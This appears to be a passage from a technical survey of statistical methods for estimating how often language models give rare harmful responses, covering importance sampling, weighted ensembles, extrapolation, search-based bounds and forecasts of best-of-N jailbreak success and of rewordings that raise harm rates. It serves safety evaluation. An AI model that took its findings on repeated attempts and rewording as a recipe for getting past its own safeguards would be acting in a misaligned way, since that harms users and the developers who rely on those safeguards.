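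Suppose the true harm rate is 0.0001, the second model's rate is 0.1, and every harmful response has a weight of 0.001. In 500 draws from the second model, about 50 are harmful. The importance sampling estimate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, which equals the true rate, and its standard error is about 13% of that rate. By contrast, 500 draws from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful responses. Counting harmful responses from the original model would require about 550,000 draws to match the precision of importance sampling.

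### Harm that the second model almost never produces

The example assumes that the second model produces harm in the same ways as the original. Suppose that the harmful responses so far are open instructions, and that the original model also hides instructions inside a fictional story at a rate of 0.0001, which brings its true harm rate to 0.0002. The second model tends to answer openly and hides instructions in a story only once in a million responses, so the weight of those responses is 0.0001 / 0.000001, or 100.

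With 500 draws, there is a 99.95% chance that no such story appears, and the estimate is then about 0.0001, half the true rate. In the other 0.05% of cases, a single story adds 100/500 to the estimate, raising it to about 0.2, a thousand times the true rate. The method is still unbiased because the estimates average 0.0002 over many runs, but a single run will almost certainly give about half the true rate.

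The evaluator would also have no warning. All 50 or so observed weights are 0.001, so the estimated standard error is about 0.000013. The true standard error is about 0.0045, seven times what it would be if the evaluator had counted harmful responses in 500 draws from the original model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the effective sample size, a common check that is high when the observed weights are similar and can stay high however much harm the sample has missed.

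Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) produced this failure in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They applied Angell and colleagues' method to a small story-writing model, with a toxicity score of 5 as the cutoff for a harmful story. On one prompt, the estimated rate was 0.000045, close to the 0.000044 from about a million ordinary draws. They then lowered the cutoff to 3 and reused the same samples. The rate from ordinary draws rose to 0.000289, but the estimate rose only to 0.000121, because the second model had been fitted to the most toxic stories and seldom wrote the milder ones. An evaluator who broadens the definition of harm therefore needs a new second model, or at least new draws to check the old one.

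### Choosing the second model

A good second model produces harm often and gives its harmful responses similar weights. Yang and colleagues separate these two requirements in a formula for the variance of the estimate. If $r$ is the second model's harm rate, and $v$ is the variance of the weights among its harmful responses divided by the square of their average, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{v}{r}\right]$$

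The first term is large when harmful responses are scarce, and the second is large when their weights are uneven. In the example with equal weights, $r = 0.1$ and $v = 0$, so the bracket equals 9 and the standard error with 500 draws is 13% of the rate. If $v$ were 10, the bracket would equal 109 and the standard error would be 47% of the rate.

In theory, the variance would be zero if the second model produced only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original model produces them. Every weight would then equal $p$, so a single draw would give the exact rate. Nobody can build this model without already knowing $p$, but evaluators can try to approximate it.

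Angell and colleagues start with versions of the original model that have been altered to different degrees. Larger alterations make harmful responses more common but also make the weights more uneven. They run a random mix of these versions on 10% of the requests and use the weighted harmful responses to estimate which version is closest to the ideal in KL divergence. They then use that version for every request, although the best version may vary by request.

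They also use two techniques to keep the weights from growing too large. One blends the original model's token probabilities into the second model's at every step, so that the second model can still produce anything the original can. The other lets the second model write only the beginning of a response and has the original finish it. The remaining tokens are then sampled with the original's own probabilities, so only the beginning affects the weight. This suits refusals, which often depend on the first few words.

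### How much sampling it saves

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of 10,000 ordinary draws. For example, it could estimate rates of around 0.0001 with 500 draws. They found similar reductions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, with larger reductions where the behavior was rarer. These are far smaller than the thousandfold reduction in the example with equal weights, presumably because real weights vary a great deal.

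The reference values are least precise for prompts with very low rates, where the method is most needed. A prompt with a rate of 0.0001 gives an average of one harmful response in 10,000 draws, but 37% of the time that many draws will include none. If they include exactly one, the 95% interval for the prompt's rate runs from about 0.000003 to 0.0006. An importance-sampling estimate could be wrong by a factor of five and still fall within that interval.

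Angell and colleagues also left out every request with no harmful response in 10,000 draws, which was 26% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 82% for Olmo. This can distort the comparison among the requests that remain. A request with a true rate of 0.00003 has a 26% chance of being included. If it is, its reference value is at least 0.0001, more than three times the true rate, so a perfect estimate would look too low.

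Estimates below 0.0001 therefore can't be checked directly. For one request to Phi-4, the method gave a rate of $5 \times 10^{-12}$. That could be right, or it could be too low because the second model happened to write only harmful responses that Phi-4 would almost never write, and none of the likelier ones.

Yang and colleagues studied rare events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately, such as whether a particular token appears anywhere in a response. At each step of an ordinary response, they recorded the probability that the token would come next, and they added up these probabilities, stopping if the token appeared. The average of these sums over many responses estimates the probability of the event, even if none of the responses contains the token.

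They trained a second model for each event and required 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. For events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in 50-token responses from the small model GPT-2, meeting this requirement took about 1,100 draws on average, compared with 92 million for counting. Even including training, the method used about 950 times less compute.

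Events that could happen in more ways were harder to estimate. When three given tokens all had to appear, in any order, importance sampling cut the number of draws by a factor of 2 to 196. But once Yang and colleagues took training into account, it beat counting on only the rarest of five such events. Harmful advice can take far more forms than three words in any order. It also lacks an obvious signal to train on, whereas the probability of a word is easy to raise directly. The savings for harm rates will therefore probably be smaller than the large savings on single tokens.

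All these methods need the model's weights to build the second model, and token probabilities from both models to compute the correction. Outside evaluators of commercial models usually have neither.

### Copying promising responses

Another approach, from Liu and colleagues, samples every token from the original model, so it needs no second model. It devotes more of its draws to responses that seem to be heading toward harm. They call this method weighted ensemble, after a technique from physics.

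Suppose an evaluator starts 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses them after ten tokens. Ninety-six look like refusals and four have started to help. The evaluator copies the four helpful beginnings at random until there are 50, which split the original four's total weight of 0.04 into 0.0008 each. The evaluator also keeps a random 50 of the refusals, which split the refusals' total weight of 0.96 into 0.0192 each. The original model then continues all 100 responses. If 10 of the 50 helpful ones end in harm and none of the refusals do, the estimate is 10 × 0.0008 = 0.008. Without the copying, the evaluator would have had only four helpful beginnings and, at the same rate, would have expected less than one harmful response.

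The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator sorts the responses, because each group keeps its total weight. Sorting badly only makes the estimate less precise. On one toxic-story prompt with a rate of about 0.000012, the best versions of the method needed about half as many samples as counting. These versions sorted early text by the model's hidden states and later text by toxicity score. Sorting by toxicity score alone needed over twice as many samples as counting, probably because a story's first few words rarely look toxic.

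Because all the text comes from the original model, researchers can reuse the same samples when the definition of harm changes. In the test with the lower toxicity cutoff, the versions of weighted ensemble that used hidden states gave estimates within about 2% of the reference, while the estimate from the second model was 58% too low.

Liu and colleagues also compared the two methods on requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate:

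| Type of request | Rate from 10,000 draws | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.0259 | 0.0179 | 0.0223 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.0379 | 0.0213 | 0.0319 |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 0.0057 | 0.0031 |

Weighted ensemble came closer every time, but this wasn't a strong test of importance sampling. For the first two types of request, the second model produced harm less often than the original did, when it was supposed to produce it more often. These rates are also high enough to estimate by counting harmful responses. With 1,024 ordinary draws, the standard errors would be about 0.0050, 0.0060 and 0.0016. The weighted ensemble estimates varied by 0.0052, 0.0076 and 0.0007 over five runs, so the method seems to have improved on counting only for the third type, illegal goods.

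Related methods break a rare event into a series of more common ones. If there are four levels of severity, and 10% of responses reach the first and 10% of those at each level reach the next, the probability of reaching the fourth is $0.1^4$, or 0.0001. An evaluator can estimate each 10% step from a few hundred samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to models whose weights the evaluator can't see. It works with pairs of prompts and responses, so its result may not be the rate for any single prompt.

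*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* instead repeatedly changes a response at random, favoring changes that raise a chosen score. Yang and colleagues tried this on their token events and found it accurate for moderately rare ones, but it found no examples of events with probabilities below about 0.00001.

### Extrapolating from common harm to rare harm

An evaluator can also measure harm where it is common and extend the trend to where it is rare. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared an early version of this idea with importance sampling. They randomized the prompt instead of the response, using greedy decoding, and estimated how often a very small model's next token would be a particular rare one. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, with about 4 billion prompts for each model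 and type of prompt.

Each method could then run the model up to about 65,000 times. The importance-sampling methods searched for prompts that triggered the rare token. The extrapolation methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity or logits on ordinary prompts, then calculated how much of its probability lay in the region that would produce the token. Both did better than simple counting, and importance sampling tended to do best. Wu and Hilton still thought extrapolation was promising because it doesn't have to find an example of the rare output.

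That advantage matters when the search fails. Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no prompt that triggers them. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such zeros using the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depends on how we penalize errors. Wu and Hilton's main score penalizes an estimate ten times too low by 6.7 points and one ten times too high by 1.4. Under a score like this, an extrapolation method that tends to overestimate did best. Under a score that penalizes the two errors more evenly, Parulekar and Liu's own method usually did best. Someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

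A 2026 method called Logit Path Extrapolation applies extrapolation to whole responses to a fixed prompt. It uses a second model that complies with harmful requests more often, and mixes the two models' logits at every token:

$$z_\alpha = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1 - \alpha)\, z_{\text{second}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the second model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the original. The evaluator measures the harm rate at several values of $\alpha$ where harm is still common, plots the logarithm of the rate against $\alpha$, and extends a straight line through the points to $\alpha = 1$. If the rate is 0.1 at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 0.01 at $\alpha = 0.6$, it falls by a factor of ten for every 0.2 increase in $\alpha$. The line then gives an estimate of 0.001 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 0.0001 for the original model.

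The developers tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B with harmful requests from a public benchmark. They took the requests that the model never complied with in 100 draws and divided them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. Measured by AUROC, the method separated the two groups as well as counting did, with up to 30 times fewer draws. It also did better than importance sampling, though that comparison used a fixed second model and omitted the selection step that Angell and colleagues rely on.

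The 30-fold saving applies to sorting prompts into these two groups, not to estimating their rates, because AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. The groups are somewhat arbitrary, since a prompt with a rate of 0.00001 would fall in the first 63% of the time and in the second otherwise.

Individual rates are likely to be much less certain. In the example, if the evaluator drew 100 responses at each of the two settings and saw two harmful ones instead of one at $\alpha = 0.6$, the prediction for the original model would rise from 0.0001 to 0.0008. Fitting the line to more points would help, but the developers' procedure stops at the first setting with no harmful responses. The last points on the line are therefore included partly because harmful responses happened to appear in those samples, which would tend to make the estimates too high.

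Also, no theory guarantees the straight line, which the developers observed when rates were below 50%. The pattern could fail for instructions hidden in stories, which the second model almost never writes. The rate of these hidden instructions would rise as $\alpha$ approached 1 while the rate of open instructions fell, and measurements at low values of $\alpha$ would not reveal this.

### Guaranteed limits from the tree of responses

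Sometimes an evaluator needs only to show that harm is possible. Bell and Fonseca (2024), in *Output Scouting*, considered an auditor with a limited number of queries who looks for catastrophic responses, such as a "yes" to "can I fire an employee for being pregnant?" Finding one proves that the harm rate isn't zero. If the auditor can also read the probability of that response, it gives a lower bound on the rate.

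Nazeri and colleagues extend this reasoning to many responses. The possible responses to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the probability of that response. An evaluator who explores part of the tree and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses gets a lower limit on the harm rate, because the unexplored parts can only increase the total. If three harmful responses have probabilities of 0.0000003, 0.0000001 and 0.00000005, the rate is at least 0.00000045. Unlike a confidence interval, this limit can't be wrong because of unlucky sampling.

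Nazeri and colleagues' program starts with an empty response and repeatedly extends the most promising partial response. It favors those that are probable and whose hidden states resemble those of harmful text. When the judge labels a partial response harmful, the program assumes that no later text could make it harmless, so it adds the partial response's whole probability to the total and moves on to others. If the program searches badly, the limit is still valid but lower than necessary.

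In one test, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive at temperature 1.0. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the harm rate was at least 0.0000004. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harm and gave a 95% interval from 0 to 0.052. Together, the two results leave a range whose upper limit is over 100,000 times its lower limit. The budget was enough for only about 70 short refusals, so more sampling would quickly reduce the upper limit.

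A tiny lower limit on the rate of harmful output doesn't show that a prompt is safe. For a similar prompt given to Phi-4, the search proved only that the rate was above about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. The true rate could be close to that, or much higher if the search missed nearly all the harmful responses.

The guarantee also depends on the judge. In most of these tests, a response counted as harmful if it contained any word from a short list. One list, for a question about breaking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, included the name of a general-purpose networking package, so a response that named the package and warned against misuse counted as harmful. The guaranteed limit applies to the rate of responses containing a listed word, and may not hold for the rate of responses that would help someone do harm.

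The same tree can give an upper limit on the rate if we assume that every unexplored path is harmful. The search method in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* keeps track of the unexplored probability by treating discarded branches as unknown. But there are so many ways to word a refusal that the unexplored paths usually hold much of the total probability. If a search covers 40% of the probability and finds harmful responses with a total probability of 0.0000004, the rate could be anything from 0.0000004 to about 0.6. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which uses a similar search to measure how often models reproduce memorized text, describes its basic upper limit as "often too loose to be useful."

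In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) predict how many responses can probably be sampled from a prompt before the first unsafe one. They predict this lower bound instead of the average because the first unsafe response can come much sooner. If the rate of unsafe responses is 0.0001, the first takes 10,000 samples on average, but there is a 5% chance that it comes within about 510. Their method builds on conformal prediction, which typically guarantees how often such bounds hold across many similar prompts, but not that the bound for any particular prompt is correct.

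## From tested prompts to new prompts and repeated use

Developers test prompts to predict what will happen in later use. Users may send a tested prompt many times, reword it, or send prompts that nobody tested. The average harm rate from a test is enough to predict the risk in only some of these cases.

### Repeating one prompt

As explained earlier, a prompt with harm rate $p$ has a $1 - (1-p)^n$ chance of producing harm at least once in $n$ independent draws. For a prompt chosen at random from a set, the chance is the average of this quantity over the set:

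$$R(n) = 1 - E\left[(1-p)^n\right]$$

Replacing $p$ with the average rate $m$ gives the right answer only if all the prompts have the same rate. The table shows $R(n)$ for the even, all-or-nothing and Beta(0.1, 0.9) sets from earlier, which all have an average rate of 0.1.

| Draws from one prompt | Even | All-or-nothing | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 10% | 41% |
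| 1,000 | Practically 100% | 10% | 53% |

For any set with average rate $m$, $R(n)$ lies between $m$, its value for the all-or-nothing set, and $1-(1-m)^n$, its value for the even set. If we know only that the average is 0.1, the risk from 100 draws could be anywhere from 10% to nearly 100%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that the average is enough to calculate the risk if every draw uses a newly chosen prompt. Each draw is then harmful with probability $m$, so 100 new prompts with one draw each give a risk of over 99.9% in all three sets. In the Beta set, someone who tries 100 different prompts is much more likely to get a harmful response than someone who regenerates the response to one prompt 100 times.

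The average itself can be hard to estimate, though. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always produces harm and the others never do. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing every dangerous prompt, which would make the estimated average zero. Among 100,000 new prompts, about ten would produce harm.

### Where power laws come from

In the Beta set, the share of prompts with no harmful response falls from 59% after 100 draws to 47% after 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in draws multiplies this share by about 0.79. The share follows a power law, proportional to $n^{-0.1}$ after $n$ draws, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many draws.

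For any single prompt, however, the chance of seeing no harm falls exponentially with the number of draws. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how these exponential curves can average to a power law across prompts.

After $n$ draws, prompts with rates far above $1/n$ have almost certainly produced harm, and prompts with rates far below $1/n$ probably haven't. The share of prompts still without harm therefore depends on how many have rates near zero. Suppose that the density of the rate distribution near zero is $C p^{b-1}$, for some positive constants $C$ and $b$. Since $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small,

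$$E\left[(1-p)^n\right] \approx \int_0^\infty C p^{b-1} e^{-np}\, dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\, n^{-b}$$

Here $\Gamma(b)$ is the gamma function, which is constant for fixed $b$. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the share without harm follows a power law with exponent $b$, the density near zero must have this power-law form.

For a Beta distribution, the exponent is the first parameter, which is 0.1 in the Beta set. If the rates were uniformly distributed between 0 and some limit, the exponent would be 1, and ten times as many draws would cut the share of prompts with no harmful responses to a tenth. The even set has no rates near zero, so its share falls exponentially with the number of draws.

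Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation against data from Hughes and colleagues, who had repeatedly tried to get harmful answers to 159 requests from several models. As attempts increased, the share of requests that had not yet produced a harmful answer followed a power law for the leading commercial models but fell faster for Llama 3 8B. Llama had given a harmful answer to every request within the sampling budget, so none of its requests had a harm rate close enough to zero to sustain a power law.

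The theorem describes what happens as the number of draws grows without limit, so no finite test can confirm that a power law will continue. If the lowest rate in a set were 0.0001, the curve could follow a power law for thousands of draws and then start to fall exponentially. If some prompts had a rate of exactly zero, the curve would level off.

A power law in the results doesn't prove that rates differ between prompts. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, derived the same law by assuming Beta-distributed rates, and this model fitted data on math and coding problems well. So did a second model, which assumed that every problem had the same rate but that repeated attempts were correlated. In one version of the second model, 100 attempts are equivalent to only about 19 independent ones. Sampling each response in a new conversation removes the most obvious source of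 correlation, which makes differences between prompts the more likely explanation for a power law.

### Extrapolating from 100 draws to 1,000

Suppose an evaluator has sampled 100 responses to each prompt and wants to know how many prompts would produce at least one harmful response in 1,000. The simplest method treats the observed fraction of harmful responses to each prompt as its true rate. It therefore predicts that any prompt with no harmful responses so far will never produce one.

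Feng, Liu and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the counts from all the prompts. If $S(n)$ is the observed share of prompts with no harm after $n$ draws, and $\hat a$ is the fitted first parameter, their main estimate for a larger number of draws $N$ is

$$\hat S(N) = S(n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat a}$$

With $S(100) = 0.59$ and $\hat a = 0.1$, this gives 0.47 for 1,000 draws, as in the Beta set.

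The tests covered 159 harmful requests, using every combination of three attack methods, two models and two judges. Each attempt sampled a new version of the prompt and a new response, so the rates apply to a request under a given attack rather than to one fixed text. Each request was attempted 10,000 times in each of the 12 combinations, which gave accurate values to compare with the predictions.

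Using 100 attempts per request, the Beta method predicted the share of requests that would produce harm within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The simple method's average error was 12.04 points. In the Beta method's worst case, the true share was 88.6%; the Beta method predicted 82.5% and the simple method predicted 67.0%.

The Beta method's predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, and underestimating is the more dangerous error in a safety forecast. The average error may also make the task look easier than it is, because the true share was above 97% in six combinations, which left almost no room to overestimate.

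The same data show how an average rate can mislead someone comparing two attacks. Against GPT-4.1 mini, with one of the judges, the fitted distributions had average rates of about 0.27 for one attack and 0.15 for another. Within 15 attempts per request, the second attack had succeeded on more requests than the first. After 1,000 attempts, the second had succeeded on 93% of requests and the first on 75%. The first attack had more requests with rates near zero, where extra attempts helped little.

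The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. Some of the other three had too many requests with observed rates near 0 or 1. The predictions were still fairly accurate in those cases, but they extended the data only tenfold.

Longer extrapolations depend heavily on rates that are too low for the test to measure well. In the Beta set, about 49% of prompts have rates below 0.001. If those rates were all zero, the share of prompts that ever produce harm would level off at about 51%. Under the Beta distribution, it would reach 76% after a million draws per prompt. A test with 100 draws from each of 1,000 prompts would produce about 10,000 harmful responses, but only four or five would come from these low-rate prompts. Feng, Liu and colleagues offer a version of their formula that allows for prompts with a rate of zero, but using it requires an estimate of how many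 there are.

### Forecasting the worst of many new prompts

A developer may also want to know how likely the worst prompt will be to produce harmful output when users send far more prompts than anyone tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts this from the highest rates in a small test.

They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Let $Q(n)$ be the rate that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which serves as a forecast of the highest rate among $n$ prompts. For many distributions of rates, theory suggests that

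$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\, n^{-\gamma}$$

for large $n$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. On suitable logarithmic scales this is a straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest rates in the test.

Suppose the line gives a rate of 0.0003 for the worst prompt in 100 and 0.018 for the worst in 1,000. The values of $-\ln Q$ are about 8 and 4, so a tenfold increase in prompts halves $-\ln Q$. Two more tenfold increases give 2 and 1, or rates of 0.14 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 0.37 for the worst in 100,000. The test could therefore predict a prompt that produces harm over a third of the time, even though no tested prompt did so more than about 2% of the time.

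To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions.

Sampling enough responses to measure all these harm rates would have taken too much computation. Most of the tests instead used the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful information, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. This is a poor substitute for the harm rate because a model can give the same information in thousands of other ways. If a prompt usually leads to a long list of instructions, the fixed sentence could have a tiny probability even if almost every response is harmful. Using this probability could therefore change how the prompts rank as well as their estimated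 rates.

The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% outside the factor of ten must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities, had a larger average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

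A smaller test came closer to measuring harm rates. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts, and counted a response as harmful if it contained a particular keyword. They used only substances for which none of the first 100 prompts had a rate above 0.5. Their forecasts of the highest rate had an average error of 0.17, and in 75% of cases were correct about whether it would exceed 0.5.

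This is encouraging, but the highest of many measured rates tends to be too high. If all 10,000 prompts had a true rate of 0.01 and each were sampled 100 times, the highest measured rate would probably be 0.06 or 0.07. The forecasts and the values they were compared with both come from repeated sampling, so both can contain this error and still agree. A keyword can also appear in a harmless response, such as a safety warning.

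Jones and colleagues also forecast the total risk from sampling one response per prompt and found that this risk can be high even when no single prompt has a high rate of harmful output.

### Testing worst-prompt forecasts with estimated harm rates

Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast using estimated harm rates instead of the probability of a fixed sentence. They asked Grok-3 to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to get past any safeguards. They estimated the harm rate of each of the resulting 7,725 prompts by importance sampling, then used a random test set of 30% of the prompts to predict the highest rate among the other 70%.

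If $F(\tau)$ is the share of tested prompts with rates of at most $\tau$, the predicted chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$P(\text{highest rate} > \tau) = 1 - F(\tau)^n$$

The predictions closely matched the results at several values of $\tau$. Angell and colleagues present the method as an application of extreme value theory, but they use the observed shares directly instead of fitting a curve to the highest rates, as Jones and colleagues do.

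As a result, the formula can't predict any rate higher than the highest one in the test. If exactly one of the roughly 2,300 test prompts had a rate above $\tau$, the formula would give a 35% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts does too, and if none did, it would give 0%. But even if we treat the test prompts as independent, finding none in 2,300 is compatible at 95% confidence with the true chance being as high as about 73%.

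The test was also easier than predicting the rates of new requests, because the random split put rewordings of nearly every request in both the test set and the set to be predicted. Keeping all the rewordings of a request in the same set would show whether the method works for untested requests.

### What counts as the same prompt

Harmless-looking changes in wording shifted the estimated rates by several orders of magnitude. The table shows the results for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes:

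| Model | Original wording | Highest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.0000009 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0000001 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

Picking the highest of 25 estimates favors any that happen to be too high, so Angell and colleagues checked the results with ordinary sampling. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 responses to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen. Most of the increase therefore can't be an error in importance sampling.

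Some rewordings also changed what the user was asking for. A request about beating up a neighbor without leaving evidence became one only about physically confronting the neighbor and avoiding detection. Another rewording dropped the user's statement that a refund claim was a trick. A model might reasonably respond differently to the new versions, so part of the variation may come from the change in meaning.

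To measure a harm rate precisely, a developer has to define the prompt as the exact text, including any system instructions. But users who want the same thing rarely type the same words. The developer may therefore care more about the harm rate of a request, which is the average rate over its possible wordings, weighted by how often people use each one.

The two rates can be very different. Suppose users of Phi-4 chose equally often among the 25 rewordings of the question about xenophobic attitudes. Even if 24 of them never produced harm, the average would be 0.19/25, or 0.0076. That is about 8,000 times the rate of the original wording. The risk from 100 draws would also depend on how users varied their wording:

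| How the user makes 100 attempts | Chance of any harm |
|---|---|
| Original wording every time | 0.009% |
| One random rewording, repeated | At least 4% |
| A new random rewording each time | At least 53% |

The second and third rows have the same average rate. They differ because someone who repeats one rewording has only a 1 in 25 chance of using the risky one, while someone who picks again each time has 100 chances to pick it.

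As with draws, one wording per request is enough to estimate the average over requests if the wordings are typical of what users write. To estimate the rate for a particular request, the evaluator needs several wordings and several draws. For Phi-4, ten thousand draws from the original wording would have given a very precise estimate for that wording but almost certainly missed the risk from the others.

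### Predicting when the first harmful response will appear

Davidov and colleagues define the time-to-unsafe-sampling, $T$, as the number of draws up to and including the first harmful one. They want their predicted lower bounds, discussed earlier, to be at or below $T$ for 90% of prompts.

If a prompt's rate is 0.001 and the draws are independent, the highest valid 90% bound is 106, because the chance that the first 105 responses are all safe is just over 90%. For a new prompt, the rate is unknown, so a statistical model has to predict the bound from the prompt's text.

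The main difficulty is that sampling often stops before any harm appears. If an evaluator draws ten safe responses and runs out of budget, $T$ could be 11 or a million. Recording it as 10 would overstate the prompt's risk, and treating the prompt as permanently safe would understate it. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Davidov and colleagues borrow methods from survival analysis, which treats such cases as incomplete observations.

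The method first trains a model on prompts with many sampled responses to predict how $T$ is distributed for any prompt. Because these predictions may be wrong, a separate set of prompts is used to calibrate them. Checking a bound of 400 takes up to 399 draws, which is too many to make for every prompt, so the method randomly chooses some prompts to sample up to a preset limit and skips the rest.

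Each sampled prompt then counts for itself and for similar prompts that were skipped, so a prompt with a 50% chance of selection gets a weight of 2. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration prompts, all with a 50% chance of selection, and 40 of the sampled ones produce harm before their predicted bounds. The estimated failure rate is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. This is below the 10% target, so the method raises the bounds until a further increase would push the estimated failure rate above 10%.

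The method sets each prompt's chance of selection to make this estimate as precise as the budget allows. A prompt that needs 400 draws is half as likely to be selected as one that needs 100, unless the budget is large enough to include both for certain. The evaluator has to fix each prompt's limit before seeing its responses, because stopping in reaction to the results would invalidate the calibration. The draws from one prompt don't have to be independent, so the method, unlike ordinary confidence intervals for a harm rate, can handle cases where earlier responses affect later ones.

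Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring toxic language. They gave Llama 3.2 1B the first half of each sentence to complete, and an automatic classifier labeled each completion as toxic or not. They drew about 30 million responses in all, including 500 for each training prompt.

The calibrated bounds held for close to 90% of the test prompts at every budget, with little variation over five runs. Without calibration, the bounds held for more than 90% of prompts but were lower than necessary. A simpler calibration method, which gave each prompt a random number of draws regardless of its text, failed too often at small budgets. With larger budgets, the main method gave higher bounds and still met the target.

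The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. In a separate test on simulated data, with 45,000 calibration prompts and weights of up to 10, the observed coverage was close to 90%, but the theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, coverage of only about 78%.

The guarantee covers the average over prompts like those tested, not each prompt, so the failures can all fall in one group. Suppose the method gives 900 of 1,000 prompts a bound of 1, which is always correct, and gives the other 100 a bound of 2,000. If those 100 prompts have harm rates of 0.01, nearly all of their bounds will be wrong, but overall coverage will still be 90%. A developer who picked the prompts with the highest bounds as the safest would choose those 100.

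For the same reason, a bound of 106 doesn't show that a prompt's harm rate is at most 0.001. That would follow only if the 90% coverage held for that particular prompt. Davidov and colleagues warn against assuming that the coverage still holds within a group of prompts selected by their bounds.

The guarantee assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. If users start asking about different topics or reword familiar requests, the bounds may fail more than 10% of the time. Recalibrating on recent prompts could correct this, but only after the developer has collected enough of them.
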